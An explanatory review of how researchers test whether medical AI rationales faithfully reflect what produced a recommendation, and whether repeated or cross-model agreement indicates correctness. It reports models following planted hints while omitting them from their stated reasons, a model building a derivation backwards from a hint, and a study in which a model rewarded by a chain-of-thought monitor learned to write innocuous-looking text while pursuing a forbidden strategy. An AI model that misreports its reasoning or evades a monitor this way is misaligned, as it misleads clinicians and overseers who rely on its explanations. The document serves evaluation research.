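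## Did the stated rationale produce the recommendation?

Two decision-support systems could use identical words to advise that the 62-year-old needs a scan because the D-dimer exceeds 500 µg/L. Only the first system's rationale is faithful, because that system does compare the D-dimer with 500. The second recommends a scan for almost anyone with chest pain and a fast pulse, then writes a rationale that fits. Checking the advice against the laboratory report, the guideline and the expert panel will give the same result for both systems, because the two texts are identical.

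To tell the systems apart, a checker has to change the input and run them again. If the stated reason is the real one, lowering the D-dimer to 490 should change the recommendation to "do not scan", and lowering it to 510 should not. Changing the patient's age to 45 should make no difference, because the rationale does not depend on age. The second system would recommend the scan every time.

These predictions come from the rationale, not from a guideline, so a system whose behavior matches them all probably has a faithful rationale, even if its advice is wrong.

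Such tests use only the system's inputs and outputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which compares faithfulness with accuracy and consistency, states that its score tests sensitivity to changed inputs and does not examine the model's mechanism.

### Removing the evidence behind a step

An ablation test removes something instead of changing its value. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran one on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 licensing-exam questions from MedQA. All three models now have newer versions.

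Each model chose an answer and listed up to five reasoning steps. Every step had to include a short reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and had the model answer the question again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal. Their main measure averages the result over the questions:

causal density = average of (steps whose removal changes the answer / steps listed)

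They also measured harmful and helpful changes separately. For questions the model first answered correctly, the damage rate is the average share of removals that made the answer wrong. For questions it first answered wrongly, the rescue rate is the average share of removals that made the answer right.

| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy after removals | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
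|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Removing a step's evidence changed the answer for only about one step in ten. For all three models, the rescue rate (wrong answers corrected) was higher than the damage rate (correct answers made wrong), whereas removing evidence that a model needs should mostly make its answers worse. Afolabi and colleagues interpret the higher rescue rates as a likely sign that the rationales were unfaithful, though not definitive proof.

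The comparison of the two rates is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero only for ChatGPT-5, where it ran from −0.54 to −0.02. The rescue rates also rest on very few questions, because the models got only 8 to 14 wrong. ChatGPT-5's 31% applies to 8 questions, which amounts to a gain of about 2.5 correct answers. Its damage rate of 5% applies to 92 questions, a loss of about 4.6. The same calculation gives a gain of about 2 and a loss of about 9.5 for Claude, and a gain of about 2.4 and a loss of about 8 for Gemini. Removing evidence therefore did more harm than good for every model, as the fall in accuracy also shows. (The paper's main text puts Claude's fall at one percentage point, but its table gives eight, which is what the damage and rescue rates imply.)

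Some of the answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. The researchers ran the models at their default settings, under which a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and their method does not include a second run on the intact question. The word "REDACTED" might also affect a model's answers by itself. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work that found little such effect, but they recommend repeating the test with a neutral placeholder.

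A more basic problem is that the test deletes a passage from the question rather than a step from the model's reasoning. The model then writes a new rationale for the shortened question, so the test measures whether the recommendation depended on that evidence, not whether the written step helped produce it.

Redacting a phrase does not always remove the evidence. In the paper's example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The researchers redact "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says he has been in hospital several times because of "his bacterial infections". A model that relied entirely on the infections could give the same answer as before.

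### When several findings point the same way

Even a perfect redaction can make a faithful rationale look unfaithful. Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis when a patient has at least two of three features: typical abdominal pain, a blood lipase at least three times the upper limit of normal, and typical changes on a scan. Suppose a patient has all three, and a simple program counts them and reports pancreatitis if the count is two or more. Its rationale lists all three findings, and is completely faithful because the program does nothing but count them. Yet if any one finding is redacted, the count is still two and the program still reports pancreatitis, so that finding appears to have played no part in the result.

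| Finding removed | Count | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Pancreatitis |
| Pain | 2 | Pancreatitis |
| Lipase | 2 | Pancreatitis |
| Scan | 2 | Pancreatitis |
| Any two | 1 | Not established |

No single removal changes the output, so the causal density is zero. A program that always output "pancreatitis", regardless of the patient, would also score zero.

Exam questions often have this kind of redundancy because their writers include several findings that point to one diagnosis. The boy's silver hair and abnormal neutrophils suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, whether or not the question mentions his infections. In most cases, removing a single finding probably wouldn't change a good doctor's answer. A causal density of 10% could therefore mean that the rationales mostly list findings that didn't affect the answer, or that they accurately list overlapping evidence.

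Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call their result a lower bound because removing one step at a time misses interactions between steps. Jiang and colleagues say more directly that such a test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. They add that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

Removing findings in combination would help. In the pancreatitis case, removing any two findings changes the answer, which reveals that the program uses them. Testing every combination of five steps would take 31 runs per question instead of five, which seems feasible for 100 questions. Removing passages that the rationale does not cite would also be a useful control. If those removals changed the answer just as often, the citations would be weak evidence of what the model used.

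Redundancy can also exist inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a language model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought. The model may have memorised the answer and also been able to derive it. The paper also cites research which found that when one internal route to an answer is blocked, another can take over. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need the deleted step, but not whether it used that step the first time.

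### Editing the reasoning itself

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, came closer to testing the written reasoning by editing the chain of thought as well as the question. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Most were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the rest were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are small or older models, and much stronger ones are now available.

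In the first part, the researchers took a model's chain of thought and cut it short, deleted a step, swapped a decisive word or changed the order of the steps. They removed the original answer and had the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Models were also no more accurate when asked for a chain of thought than when asked for the answer directly. These results are fairly good evidence that the models did not need the written steps to answer these questions.

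However, the full question was still in the prompt, so a model could ignore the damaged text and solve the problem from scratch. It might have used its original steps the first time and switched to another method when they no longer made sense. Tests on harder problems could also give a different result. Barez and colleagues describe some researchers' view that a model relies on its chain of thought when a problem is too difficult to solve without intermediate steps, and suggest assessing faithfulness task by task.

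In the second part, Xu and colleagues changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or sex, whether a finding was present, or how severe it was. They then checked whether the new chain of thought mentioned the change and whether the answer changed:

chain-decoupling rate = cases with neither a mention nor a changed answer / all such edits

The average rate was 72.9%. In one example, the original question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the edited version asks about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer, acetazolamide. This looks like a real failure to use the question, since the model's text contradicts it.

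Some cases in the 72.9% are less clear. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the model is faulted for not mentioning the change. But a brief rationale may sensibly omit a detail that does not matter. If an edit changes the age of a patient with a broken wrist from 30 to 40, a rationale that never mentions age would count as decoupled even though it is not misleading.

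A low decoupling rate is not necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and changed its answer after 44% of the edits meant to alter clinical evidence. Its answers were probably unstable, which would lower the rate without making its rationales more faithful.

### Suggesting an answer

In hint injection, a checker adds something to the input that should not decide the answer, then looks for it in the rationale. For example, the checker could add "the consultant thinks this patient needs a scan" to a case in which the chest-pain system would otherwise advise against one. If the system then recommends the scan but its rationale mentions only the D-dimer, the rationale has left out the hint that changed the recommendation.

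The test gives two numbers:

hint adherence = runs that choose the suggested answer / all runs with a hint

acknowledgement among switches = switched answers whose rationale mentions the hint / all answers that switched to the hint

An advantage over ablation is that the tester knows what caused the switch. Redundant evidence cannot mask the hint's influence, because the test includes only cases where adding the hint changed the answer. Ordinary variation between runs can still produce a few switches that the hint didn't cause.

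Afolabi and colleagues used the same 100 questions for this test and added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." When the hint was right, the models chose the suggested answer 99% to 100% of the time. When it was wrong, they still usually followed it:

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Followed wrong hint | Rationales mentioning wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
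| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the hint in 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned it. When Claude mentioned the hint, a reader would at least have seen that there was one to question.

Claude never mentioned the correct hints, although in 11% of those cases its answer differed from the one it gave without a hint. These cases may be the hardest for a clinician to notice, because both the answer and the medical facts in the rationale could be right. Claude may have mentioned wrong hints more often because they conflict with the evidence in the question.

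The mention counts are probably a little low, because a program searched the rationales for phrases such as "according to the hint" and could miss subtler references. The prompt also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room for anything except the medical argument.

How bad it is to follow such a hint is also debatable. A user who writes that the correct answer is B might know that it is, and developers train these models to consider what users write. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found that models similarly tend to accept medical evidence in the prompt. When the treatments in real trial reports were replaced with nonsense words or toxic substances, leading models mostly took the altered evidence at face value and gave confident answers without caveats. A model that treats its prompt as true will follow many hints, but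 its rationale should still mention them.

### Cues from the position of the answer

A less explicit cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question whose right answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, and their accuracy was 1 to 10 percentage points higher than with unbiased examples. When B was the right answer, accuracy stayed the same for Claude and fell slightly for the others.

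None of the rationales mentioned the position of the answers. This is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because a faithful rationale need not mention a cue that did not affect the answer. Barez and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, the same kind of cue reduced accuracy by as much as 36% in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The newer models may be more robust, or the MedQA questions may be easy enough to answer without the cue.

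### More hints, and a problem with the score

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested a wider range of hints on 1,804 medical questions. The seven kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a reference to clinical guidelines, a highlighted option and a reminder of the model's supposed previous answer. Each kind had two versions that favoured different options. The seven models tested included GPT-4o, o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B, all now outdated.

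Ji and colleagues combined resistance to hints and acknowledgement of hints into a safety score and plotted it against accuracy. A model on the 45° line would have equal safety and accuracy scores. No model rose above the line, and QwQ-32B came closest at 43.81°. The researchers conclude that the trade-off between safety and accuracy is universal.

Their formula for faithfulness makes this hard to interpret because it divides the number of switches in which the model mentioned the hint by all hinted cases, including those in which the model did not switch. Suppose one model switches in 10% of cases and always mentions the hint, while another switches in 60% and mentions the hint in a third of those. The first model scores 10% for faithfulness and the second scores 20%, although the first mentioned every hint that changed its answer. A model that ignores every hint scores zero. Dividing by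 the number of switches instead would give the first two models 100% and 33%, and the model that never switched would have no score.

### Is a rationale unfaithful if it omits the hint?

Barez and colleagues consider these omissions a serious problem. In their view, a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output, though it need not report every internal computation. A hint that changes the answer is causally important, so a rationale that omits it is unfaithful by this standard. In research they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

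A model can construct a rationale to fit an answer it has already been given. In one example, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation ending in 4. Researchers who analyzed its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4. Similarly, if a referral letter suggested embolism, a clinical system could pick out the findings that support embolism and present them as the reason for the diagnosis.

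Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. A language model performs many computations at once, and a few sentences must leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava reran the hint test on general-knowledge and reasoning questions with small open models, and at least 80% of the rationales for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then tested those rationales in other ways.

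One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. The chains therefore contributed to the answer in a substantial minority of cases, even though they did not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales for each question and measured the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 samples and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and more samples made little difference for less obvious hints. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise with more samples as a sign that many rationales omit the hint because they compress the model's reasoning, not because they misrepresent it.

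This is weaker support than the 90% suggests. If each run mentions the hint with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one mention in *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 13% and *k* at 16, the result is 89%. A model could therefore roughly match the reported figure while omitting the hint from 87% of its rationales. A clinician normally sees one rationale, so the chance that a single run mentions the hint matters more.

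Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into a part that goes directly to the answer and a part that goes through the rationale. In the chest-pain case, let the old rationale be the one written without the hint and the new rationale the one written with it. Then:

direct effect = P(scan, with hint and old rationale) − P(scan, no hint and old rationale)

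indirect effect = P(scan, no hint and new rationale) − P(scan, no hint and old rationale)

Suppose the system gives the scan a probability of 30% with the old rationale and without the consultant's opinion. Adding the opinion but keeping the old rationale raises this to 50%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Removing the opinion and inserting the new rationale gives 45%, so the indirect effect is 15 points. The new rationale could help to produce the recommendation without ever mentioning the consultant, for example by emphasising the raised D-dimer and leaving out the patient's age.

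Zaman and Srivastava found positive indirect effects for all their small models with the professor hint. Some larger models showed them too, although the effect was negative for Qwen3-32B with one type of hint. The judge model that looked for mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of only 31%. But the findings did not change when the researchers used only rationales without any of the hint's words and repeated both the three-dots test and a test that made the model unlearn individual steps.

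The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all rationales are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete one can be useful. The mediation results seem to refute the idea that a rationale that doesn't mention the hint must have had no effect on the answer. But a clinician who reads that the patient needs a scan because of the D-dimer wants to know whether the system would have recommended it without the consultant's opinion. If it would not have, the rationale has left out the most useful fact about the recommendation, and it hardly matters to the clinician whether researchers call this unfaithful or incomplete.

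Barez and colleagues discuss the view that an unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine, which the doctor can then check. But the textbook argument could hide a systematic error in the copying, and the doctor would see no sign of it until the model was used on a patient whose resemblance to those cases was misleading.

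Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and checked the results for medicine and two other high-stakes fields by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought faithfully describing the model's computation.

### What is known about newer models

The clinical tests described here do not include any flagship model released in 2026. Afolabi and colleagues' models date from 2025, and the newest model in Xu and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also from that year. Xu and colleagues did not have the chain-of-thought text for Claude Haiku 4.5 or the two GPT models, so they could not calculate a decoupling rate for these models and relied on changes in the answers.

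Evidence from outside medicine does not support a simple forecast. Training a model to reason at length seems to help. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 did so only 7% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39% in the other study, so it depends on the hints and the scoring. Barez and colleagues also report some evidence that larger models explain themselves more faithfully and some that they hide biases better.

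Training can also make a rationale less informative. In one experiment, developers rewarded a model for a chain of thought that a monitor found acceptable, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out the forbidden strategy. A clinical developer who rewarded rationales for agreeing with guidelines could run into a milder version of this problem. The rationales might pass more guideline checks without the guidelines influencing the recommendations any more than before.

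### Looking inside the model

A more direct approach is to change the model's internal values, known as activations, instead of its text. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two versions of a case, for example with D-dimers of 580 and 300, and copies some of the activations from the second run into the first. If the recommendation changes from "scan" to "do not scan", those activations carried information that affected it. To test the rationale, the researcher would also have to show that the information passed through the written step about the D-dimer and did not bypass it.

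Jiang and colleagues looked for clinical work that used causal mediation on internal representations, or that measured the gap between a model's internal and stated reasoning, and found none. They did a narrative review with one person screening the sources, so they may have missed some. They say such work exists only for general-purpose tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), a paper from that general literature, notes that the interpretation of patching depends heavily on how researchers measure the change in output.

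Researchers have looked inside models for medical knowledge. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) uses activation patching and removes whole layers to locate knowledge about patients, diseases and drugs. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) investigates where biomedical models represent groups of drugs, and *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) examines which internal components help a model process specialist terms. Finding that a model represents "anticoagulant" in a certain layer does not show that it used this knowledge when it advised against a drug, or that its stated reason was the real one.

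Extending these methods to clinical rationales would be difficult. Barez and colleagues point out that the most detailed techniques scale poorly to large models. They add that most of these techniques analyse one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a reasoning step usually spans many words. Patching also requires access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial models do not normally give their customers. A hospital could test its chest-pain system by changing the D-dimer or adding a consultant's opinion, but it would generally need the developer's cooperation to examine the model's activations.

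## Does repeated or shared agreement show sound reasoning?

A hospital that cannot inspect a model's activations can still repeat a question, reword it or put it to a different model. These checks are easy to run because they need no guideline, expert panel or answer key. If a system recommends a scan in one run and advises against it in the next, one of the answers must be wrong, but it is harder to say what the hospital has learned when the answers agree.

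A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable next word. At 1, it picks words in proportion to their probabilities.

### Measuring agreement

Answer consistency for one question is:

answer consistency = runs that give the most common answer / all runs

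If the chest-pain system recommends the scan in 8 of 10 runs, its answer consistency on that question is 0.8. Shang, Chang and Yang (2025), in *Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering*, average this figure over all questions to get one number for a model.

The number depends on how many answers are possible, and with only two it cannot fall below 0.5. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, four models, including ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the same answers in a later session to 93% to 95% of single-choice questions, but to only 72% to 84% of multiple-choice questions.

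To compare explanations, a program converts each one into a vector and averages the cosine similarity over every pair of runs:

explanation similarity = sum of similarities over all pairs / number of pairs

Ten runs give 45 pairs.

For the concepts that explanations cite, the usual measure is the Jaccard index:

concept overlap = concepts on both lists / concepts on either list

Suppose one run cites the D-dimer, heart rate and pleuritic pain, and another cites the D-dimer, Wells score and the patient's age. They share one of five distinct concepts, so the overlap is 0.2. The index falls quickly as lists differ, and two lists of five concepts each with three in common score only 3/7, or 0.43.

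The checker calculates the share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the original, and the share of questions on which two models give the same answer.

### Why a repeated answer might be right

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, the best-known use of repetition. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes the method as sampling several chains of thought and keeping the most frequent answer. The idea is that mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, while sound lines of reasoning reach the same answer.

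Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one in 70% of runs. If the runs are independent, a majority vote of five runs will be right 84% of the time. On a question that the model gets right in only 30% of runs, the vote will be right just 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be chosen. It raises overall accuracy when that answer is usually right, as it did in the Med-TIV study.

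A system can also use agreement as a measure of confidence and withhold an answer when its runs disagree. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* tested this in 2023 with 41 runs per question from Google's Flan-PaLM, a model long since replaced. When the system withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, it answered 82.5% of the remaining MedQA questions correctly.

### Clinical evidence that inconsistency predicts error

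The best recent clinical evidence comes from radiology. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now replaced. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1 and then grouped its own answers by meaning, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as one answer. With *P* for the share of answers in each group, the researchers calculated:

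entropy = −Σ *P* log₁₀ *P*

The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers mean the same thing and about 1.18 if they all differ. Keeping only questions with an entropy of 0.3 or less raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3% but discarded more than half the questions. For GPT-4.1, the abstract reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8%. However, the results for the two datasets combine to 68.3%, which matches the 13.5-point gain in the paper's table, so the abstract's 63.8% appears to be an error.

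Much of the gain came from discarding difficult types of question. One dataset had 125 questions each on the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. Filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on this dataset from 59.0% to 79.0%, but it kept 114 of the questions on scan type and only 11 of those on abnormalities, which GPT-4o usually got wrong. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, the change in mix would have raised overall accuracy to about 73%. Only about 6 points came from separating right answers from wrong ones within a type. A filter that detects difficult types is still useful, but a hospital could get some of that benefit by not asking the model about abnormalities.

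Questions about abnormalities are also the closest to diagnosis. GPT-4.1 passed the strict filter on 31 of them and got 3 of those right (9.7%), compared with 12.8% on all 125.

The threshold of 0.3 would also be too lenient for a decision with two possible answers, because the entropy of two answers can barely exceed 0.3. If the chest-pain system recommended the scan in 9 of 15 runs and advised against it in the other 6, the entropy would be 0.29 and the recommendation would pass.

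### Consistent and wrong

A model can give the same answer twice and still be wrong, though inconsistent answers can be a warning. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, several models took the Chinese nurse licensing exam twice. GPT-4o gave the same answer both times to 166 of 237 questions, and 24 of those answers were wrong.

The gap can be much wider. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026) showed four models X-rays of 65 broken hands, five times each. They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss's kappa, which can compare more than two sets of answers.

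| Model | Accuracy | Kappa between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 64.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 0.33 |

The most consistent model was wrong more often than right. Every hand in the study had a fracture, so a model that always answered "no fracture" would have been perfectly consistent and never right. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* reports a similar pattern in electrocardiogram reading, where the most accurate model was the least consistent and the most consistent was the least accurate. Newer versions of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models in the table are now available.

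These results are compatible with Wienholt and colleagues' because one set compares questions within a model and the other compares models. A model is more likely to be wrong on questions where its answers vary, but a model whose answers vary less than another's is not necessarily better.

More consistent models may even make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether a model that writes something to a specification later judges that its output meets it. For example, a model rewrites a question so that "none of the above" is correct, then has to answer it. Across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the more consistent ones reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers found no such link within a single model.

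Even when one model repeatedly gives the same answer, that agreement can be too weak a sign of correctness to rely on. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and calculated a confidence score from repeated runs, where 100 means every run agreed. The score averaged 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Taking the majority answer changed the results by less than one percentage point. Giving the models a short explanation written by a clinician raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%, but the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote it, so this is an upper limit on how much a good source could help.

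*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* likewise found that agreement between runs overstated the accuracy of o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and that the problem was worse for smaller models.

Changing how a question is presented can expose some errors that repeating it does not. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs on a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding then reordered the options on 48 questions without changing their content. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. Part of the models' apparent confidence therefore came from the order of the options. These models are old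 and the questions are not clinical, but a hospital that gives a model a list of options could easily run the same test.

Rewording the description of the patient would not expose the error in the chest-pain case, because a system that compares every D-dimer with 500 µg/L will recommend the scan each time.

### Consistency and the reasons a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, from September 2026, compares agreement with faithfulness, whereas the studies above compare it with accuracy. The researchers gave 150 MedQA questions to six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. The GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models now have successors.

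Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. In a separate ablation test, each model cited up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers counted a concept as causal if removing mentions of it from the question changed the answer.

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this test. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). It also fell as answer consistency rose, with a rank correlation of −0.466 over the 900 combinations of model and question. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with a concept overlap of 9.3%.

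The researchers conclude that a model with stable answers may be relying on a stable shortcut, and that models can reach the same answer through different reasoning. Both are possible, but the experiment establishes neither.

### Asking again without removing anything

Like Afolabi and colleagues' ablation test, this one has no reported control in which the researchers asked again without removing anything, so some answers may have changed by chance. The size of this effect depends on how much a model's answers vary. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of runs that give each answer, then:

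chance that two runs differ = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

If a model's answers to a question split 70/30, two runs will differ 42% of the time. With a 95/5 split, they will differ 9.5% of the time. Removing an irrelevant word would therefore make a concept look causal far more often on a question with the 70/30 split. This alone would produce a negative correlation between answer consistency and the share of causal concepts. It could also explain the higher share for incorrect answers, since models tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong.

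The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect for each model. If a model's average answer consistency is *c*, the average chance that two runs differ is at least 1 − *c*, and can be as high as 2*c*(1 − *c*) if no question has more than two competing answers.

| Model | Answer consistency | Changes expected from variation alone | Changes after removing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8–15% | 25% |
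| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 17–28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 92% | 8–15% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9–16% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 4–8% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 27–39% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, random variation could account for all the changes. For the other three, removing concepts probably had an effect. This estimate assumes that the removal test also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which the paper does not specify. At a lower temperature, fewer answers would change by chance. The researchers could measure the chance variation directly by repeating each intact question as many times as they asked the shortened ones, then subtract that rate of change from the rate in the removal test.

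The same problem affects the paper's rewording test, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each question. The models kept their answers for 49% to 90% of the paraphrases. Most models would have kept their answers about as often if asked the original question again. Only OpenBioLLM's rate of 49% is clearly lower than the 61% to 73% that its variation between runs would predict.

The paper's worked example also suggests that chance changes entered the count. In it, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the mother took lithium early in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts, and the researchers counted three as causal. Two of those three are "DiGeorge Syndrome" and "Hypoparathyroidism". The printed case description names neither, and the model inferred both from the findings. If the full question does not name them either, there was nothing to remove,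 and the answer must have changed for some other reason.

Some of the paper's numbers do not match. The headline causal share is 23.3%, but the six models' shares average 25%, as do the shares for correct and incorrect answers when weighted by the number of answers. DeepSeek's explanation similarity is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. MiniMax has the highest answer consistency in one table, at 0.93, but in another it has 0.91 and MedGemma has 0.96. These differences would not change the conclusions, but they make the exact values less reliable.

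### Different reasons or different words?

The paper also reports how much a model's concepts overlapped when it answered the same question twice. The average over the six models is about 7%, so two runs of one model had no more in common than two different models, which overlapped by 8.8%. The low overlap between models therefore doesn't by itself show that they had different reasons for the same answers.

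Different wording is a simpler explanation than every model finding new reasons on each run, though that is also possible. One run might cite "raised D-dimer" and another "D-dimer of 580 µg/L". A program that compares the phrases literally finds no overlap, and the paper describes no step for matching synonyms. Whole explanations were fairly similar from run to run, with average similarity scores between 0.66 and 0.89, but a shared topic can also produce high scores.

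To find out, someone would have to group the concepts by meaning, as Wienholt and colleagues' method does with answers, and recalculate the overlap. Even then, low overlap would not show that either model's reasoning was unsound. Two doctors could both be right to doubt a pulmonary embolism, one because the D-dimer is below the age-adjusted cut-off and the other because the patient has a fever and a productive cough.

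### How much a second model adds

The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. They are both wrong on 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 6.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

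Models that are both wrong may still give different answers, which would alert the clinician. The error rate among cases where they agree therefore depends on the number of possible answers:

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Wrong when they agree, two possible answers | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Wrong when they agree, four possible answers | 0.4% | 4.3% |

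The last row assumes that independent models choose among the three wrong answers at random, and that the correlated models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For a decision such as whether to scan, a second model whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.6 would reduce the error rate only from 10% to 6.9%, and only in cases where the two models agree.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using the two best models available may therefore provide a less independent check than it seems to.

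Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, including newer models and in other fields. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 science questions. Both were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Based on how often each model picks each letter, about 5 matches would have been expected. Some questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would also make good models agree on a "wrong" answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

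The rate of shared errors also depends on the denominator. Kim and colleagues divide by the cases in which both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by the cases in which at least one is wrong. For the correlated models with four possible answers, the first method gives 60% and the second 28%.

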